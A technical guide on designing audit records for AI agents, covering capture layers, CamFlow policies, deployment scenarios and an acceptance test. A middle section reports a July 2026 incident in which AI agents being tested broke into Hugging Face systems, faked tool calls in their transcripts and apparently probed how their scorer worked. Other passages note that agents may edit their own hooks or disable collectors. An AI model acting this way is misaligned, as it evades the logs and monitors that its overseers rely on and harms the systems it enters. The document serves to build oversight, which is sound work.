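A capture design consists of one or more layers, rules for what each layer records, and a way to join the results. It's best to make the decisions in this order, because the early ones rule out options for the later ones:

1. Write down the questions that the records must answer. "Which subagent changed this file?" requires spawns, tool calls and file writes. "Did customer data leave the machine?" requires reads and network connections, but perhaps not spawns. Any question about instructions means that some layer has to store message text.
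2. Decide whom the record must not have to trust. This could be the agent, the orchestrator, the host's administrator or an outside provider. None of them should be the only source of evidence about their own conduct.
3. List the machines you control, and how far your control goes. You might have administrator rights on the host, access to a single container, or only a client that sends requests to someone else's service.
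4. Decide whether denied attempts matter. If they do, an LSM program placed last in the list won't be enough, because it records only approved operations. If a user declines a permission prompt, only the agent's own software can record it.
5. Set a tolerable event loss. If 95% of three-link chains must survive, then (1 − p)³ must be at least 0.95, so the loss rate *p* can be at most 1.7%. For ten-link chains, the limit is 0.5%.
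6. Pick the fewest layers that answer the questions under these conditions. Every extra layer needs maintenance and another join, so leave out any layer that doesn't help to answer a question on the list.

The person who must not have to trust the record's keeper is often a customer. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash chain. Anyone can check the chain without a key or an account. To catch an operator who rewrites the whole chain, Kuan proposes a witness outside the operator's control, which periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. (He hopes to fund the project by selling this service.)

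A witness can detect the deletion of records it has already counted, but not an action that the package never recorded or a record that the operator removed before the witness's next count. Halo-record also stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments. This protects private data, but anyone who needs the text of an instruction must keep it somewhere else.

### Recording less without losing the answer

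A smaller graph takes less space and is faster to search. CamFlow lets administrators choose what to record with a policy file, whose main settings are:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `all=false` | Records only what the policy selects |
| `track` | Records flows into and out of a chosen file, and the activity of processes that run it |
| `propagate` | Does the same, and also follows whatever receives information from the file |
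| `opaque` | Ignores a chosen object |
| `node_filter` and `relation_filter` | Discard chosen types of node or edge |

A policy can also select objects by user, group, network address, security label or cgroup.

Suppose an administrator wants to know where data from report.csv goes, and sets `propagate` on the file. When process 4100 reads the file for subagent B, CamFlow starts tracking the process, and then the socket the process uses to send data. The administrator can trace the data without recording the whole machine.

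This policy wouldn't show where the figures in report.csv came from. Python had already read its inputs before it wrote the file, and CamFlow didn't record those reads because nothing yet connected the process to report.csv. Pasquier and colleagues explain that tracing where data came from requires all the flows into an object, while tracing where it went requires all the flows out. They consider `propagate` suitable for tracing where data went, but not necessarily for tracing where it came from.

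In practice, nobody can list a future file's inputs in advance, so an investigator who wants to trace the file's origins has to record everything that might contribute to it. For an agent, this could mean recording all activity in its container. The trail would then end at any input file that a process outside the container had made.

Filters need similar care, because CamFlow doesn't propagate tracking through the types they exclude. Excluding pipes would shrink the graph but stop CamFlow from following the Python script's printed output back to process 4100.

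The measured reductions are modest. When Pasquier and colleagues downloaded one web page, leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the provenance data by 20%, from 12.45 to 9.98 kB. They expect much larger reductions when only a few applications matter, but don't measure them. With selective capture, the postmark benchmark took 6% longer than on an unmodified kernel, compared with 11% longer for whole-system capture. Some overhead remains because CamFlow still has to attach data to kernel objects and check the policy.

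### Four deployments

#### A coding agent on a laptop

A developer wants to know what a coding agent changed and which request led to each change. She controls the machine, and she doesn't want to rely on the agent's own description of its work.

She should use the agent product's hooks and, on Linux, an eBPF collector limited to the agent's process tree. The hooks record the tool calls, including file edits the agent makes inside its own process and requests she refuses. The collector records what the agent's shell commands do. She could try AgentSight before building anything herself.

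On macOS or Windows, she can use hooks and the session files that the agent saves. She could also compare snapshots of the project folder taken before and after each command to see which files changed. However, snapshots don't show which process made a change, and Houssel and colleagues point out that an attacker can act between two snapshots and leave no trace.

The main remaining gap is that a coding agent may be able to edit its hook settings and session files, because it usually runs under the developer's account. Sending copies to another machine protects the records already made. A collector that follows only the process tree may also miss a scheduled job that the agent leaves behind.

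#### Many agents in containers on your own hosts

The operator of these hosts can use every layer except perhaps the model runtime. The main question is usually which agent instance caused an effect, and the agents' code may be hostile or compromised.

The best design here captures spawns in the orchestrator, the link between agents and processes in the tool executor, and process and file activity in the host kernel. Each agent instance should have its own process and container, so that a spawn causes a kernel event and a file read by agent B in its own process no longer appears to have been read by agent A.

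For the kernel layer, eAudit is the safest choice at present because an independent team found that it lost no witness events. It also observes system call exits, where refusals appear. Its weaknesses are io_uring, which the operator should turn off if possible, and the race over file names. If hostile agents make that race a serious concern, LSM programs attached to each container's cgroup are a good addition on Linux 6.0 or later, but the operator would first need to measure how many events these programs lose.

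Stronger isolation can make the kernel layer less useful. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a collector on the host can't observe the processes inside it. The operator can put a collector in the virtual machine, but an agent with administrator rights might disable it. Otherwise, the operator can record only the network traffic and disk changes visible from outside.

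#### Agents in a managed service without kernel access

If the customer supplies the agent's code but a cloud platform runs the containers and controls the kernel, the customer should record spawns in the orchestrator and tool calls in the executor. Each record should be sent out of the container immediately, since the container may soon disappear.

If the effects of child processes matter, the executor can run selected commands under strace. Tracing every command would probably be too slow for agents that read and write a lot. The executor should start those commands under strace rather than attach to them later, because a hostile process can occupy its only tracer slot and block a later attachment. If the platform forbids tracing, the executor can take snapshots before and after each command instead.

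All these records come from code in the same container as the agent, which is a serious weakness if the agent turns hostile. An outside witness can protect records after they leave the container, but can't show that they were true when the executor wrote them. The customer also has to trust the platform's administrators.

#### Model and tools both run by others

When a company sends requests to one provider's model and uses tools on other providers' servers, it controls only its own client or orchestrator. It should therefore send all this traffic through one gateway and store the full requests and replies there, with an identifier for each agent instance. It should also ask the providers to keep that identifier in their own logs.

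Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a similar recording point in *Agent-Native Applications*. Their "agent mesh" is a layer that relays interactions between agents, tools and data sources, applies the application's rules and produces audit events. They have prototyped some of the core mechanisms.

A gateway can record that a tool server returned "file saved", but not whether the server saved the file or what else it did. If the provider also runs the orchestrator, the company may not learn about spawns either. If a tool's actions could do real damage, the only good solution is to move the tool to a machine the company controls.

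### Records from the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had unusually extensive records, but there were still important gaps in them.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The company reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox it had used, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Kuan told Help Net Security that, according to Hugging Face's write-up, the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

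The actions were also spread very unevenly over time. About 44% of them (7,677) took place on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct all the actions by hand.

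Hugging Face and OpenAI had no common identifier for the activity. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. These matches connected the two investigations but didn't identify individual agents. Until early July, many OpenAI workloads had shared one credential for that server, so a log that identified users only by credential couldn't have distinguished the agents.

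*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their two main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning.

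| Question | What the records could show |
|---|---|
| Which agents took part? | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for use of the board, so the set may lack a few agents that communicated elsewhere. |
| When did each action happen? | Transcripts had only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated the times in between and checked their method against 20 exact ones. |
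| What did each agent do? | Most transcripts lacked a little activity, partly because of container resets. Together they covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. |
| Did the recorded commands really run? | Not always. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false tool calls that the agents had arranged. |
| Did agents delete any records? | The investigators found no successful deletion but couldn't rule it out. |
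| Why did many agents stop at about the same time on 12 July? | The investigators don't know. |

The false tool calls matter most for the choice of a capture layer. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run `echo REAL; sleep`, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and the recorded command had never run. An independent log of process creation might have exposed such a mismatch, if the agents couldn't alter it too. All the false calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and they acknowledge they could have missed subtler ones.

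OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false calls in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues published their report before seeing OpenAI's, and neither report resolves the difference. The two may cover different logs or different attempts. OpenAI is now adding sensors on its hosts, which should provide some evidence independent of the transcripts.

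The records also led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from a log of actions that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Reasoning text is better evidence of motive than a log of actions, though it isn't proof.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 worth of free API credits on AI agents to analyse the data. One agent initially missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. A design that records everything therefore needs tests of the analysis as well as the capture.

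### An acceptance test for agents

Wijk and colleagues checked their transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. A team can check its own capture design in a similar way before an incident, using a workload for which it already knows the right answers.

The orchestrator starts 20 subagents at once. Each subagent runs five shell commands, and each shell starts three child processes. The records should contain:

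- 20 spawns;
- 20 × 5 = 100 tool calls;
- 100 shells + (100 × 3) children = 400 process creations.

Each of the 400 processes should be traceable to exactly one subagent. If every subagent has its own operating-system process, the expected number of process creations rises to 420.

A real model might skip a command or run it twice, so the team should replace the model with a small program that returns prepared tool calls. All 100 calls can use the same command:

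```
echo $$ >> shells.txt; /bin/true; /bin/true; /bin/true; :
```

The first part saves the shell's process number. Each `/bin/true` starts a program that does nothing and exits. The final colon is a command built into the shell. Without it, some shells would run the last program in their own process, reducing the count from 400 to 300.

Each subagent should have its own working directory, so that its copy of shells.txt shows which shells belong to it. The commands are identical because distinctive ones would make it too easy to link the records by matching text. In containers, the team may have to convert the process IDs in shells.txt to the host's process IDs.

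The first run should use one subagent and one command, which should produce one spawn, one tool call and four process creations. The team can then run the full test, first on a quiet machine and later during the busiest normal workload. The results in the table assume that the subagents don't have their own processes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No spawns, even in the small run | Nobody enabled the hook or span that records them |
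| Fewer than 20 spawns | Trace sampling, lost spans or several instances with the same identifier |
| More than 20 spawns | The count includes follow-up messages or retries |
| Fewer than 100 tool calls | Some calls bypass the instrumented executor, or some of its records are missing |
| 100 tool calls but no process creations | The collector is watching the wrong host, container or virtual machine |
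| 100 process creations | The collector records the shells but doesn't follow their children |
| 300 process creations | The collector starts too late to record each shell, or the shell ran the last program in its own process |
| A shortfall only in the busy run | Event loss |
| More than 400 process creations | The collector counts threads, or the executor starts helper processes |
| 400 process creations, some without a subagent | A link between layers is missing |
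| 400 process creations, some with the wrong subagent or with two | The link is ambiguous, perhaps because it relies on a time window |

A small loss in one layer can have a larger effect on the joined record. Each of the executor's 100 process records accounts for a shell and its three children. If 5 of those records are missing, 20 processes in the joined record will not be linked to a subagent, even though the kernel's log can still contain all 400 process creations.

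Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty about event loss. A collector that lost 0.5% of events at random would still record all 400 creations about 13% of the time (0.995⁴⁰⁰), and would do so twice in a row about 2% of the time. A team that needs a loss rate below 0.5% should run the test at least twice. Real losses come in bursts, so the team also needs the larger witness-event test under heavy load.

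A design could trace all 400 processes correctly and still confuse two subagents that read files inside a shared process. The team should add one such read per subagent and check that the design traces each of the 20 reads to the subagent that made it. If denied attempts matter, the team should also add 20 forbidden writes and check that the records show them as refused.

If the design uses a hash chain and a witness, a tester should delete a record that the witness has already counted, recalculate the later hashes and rerun the verification, which should fail.
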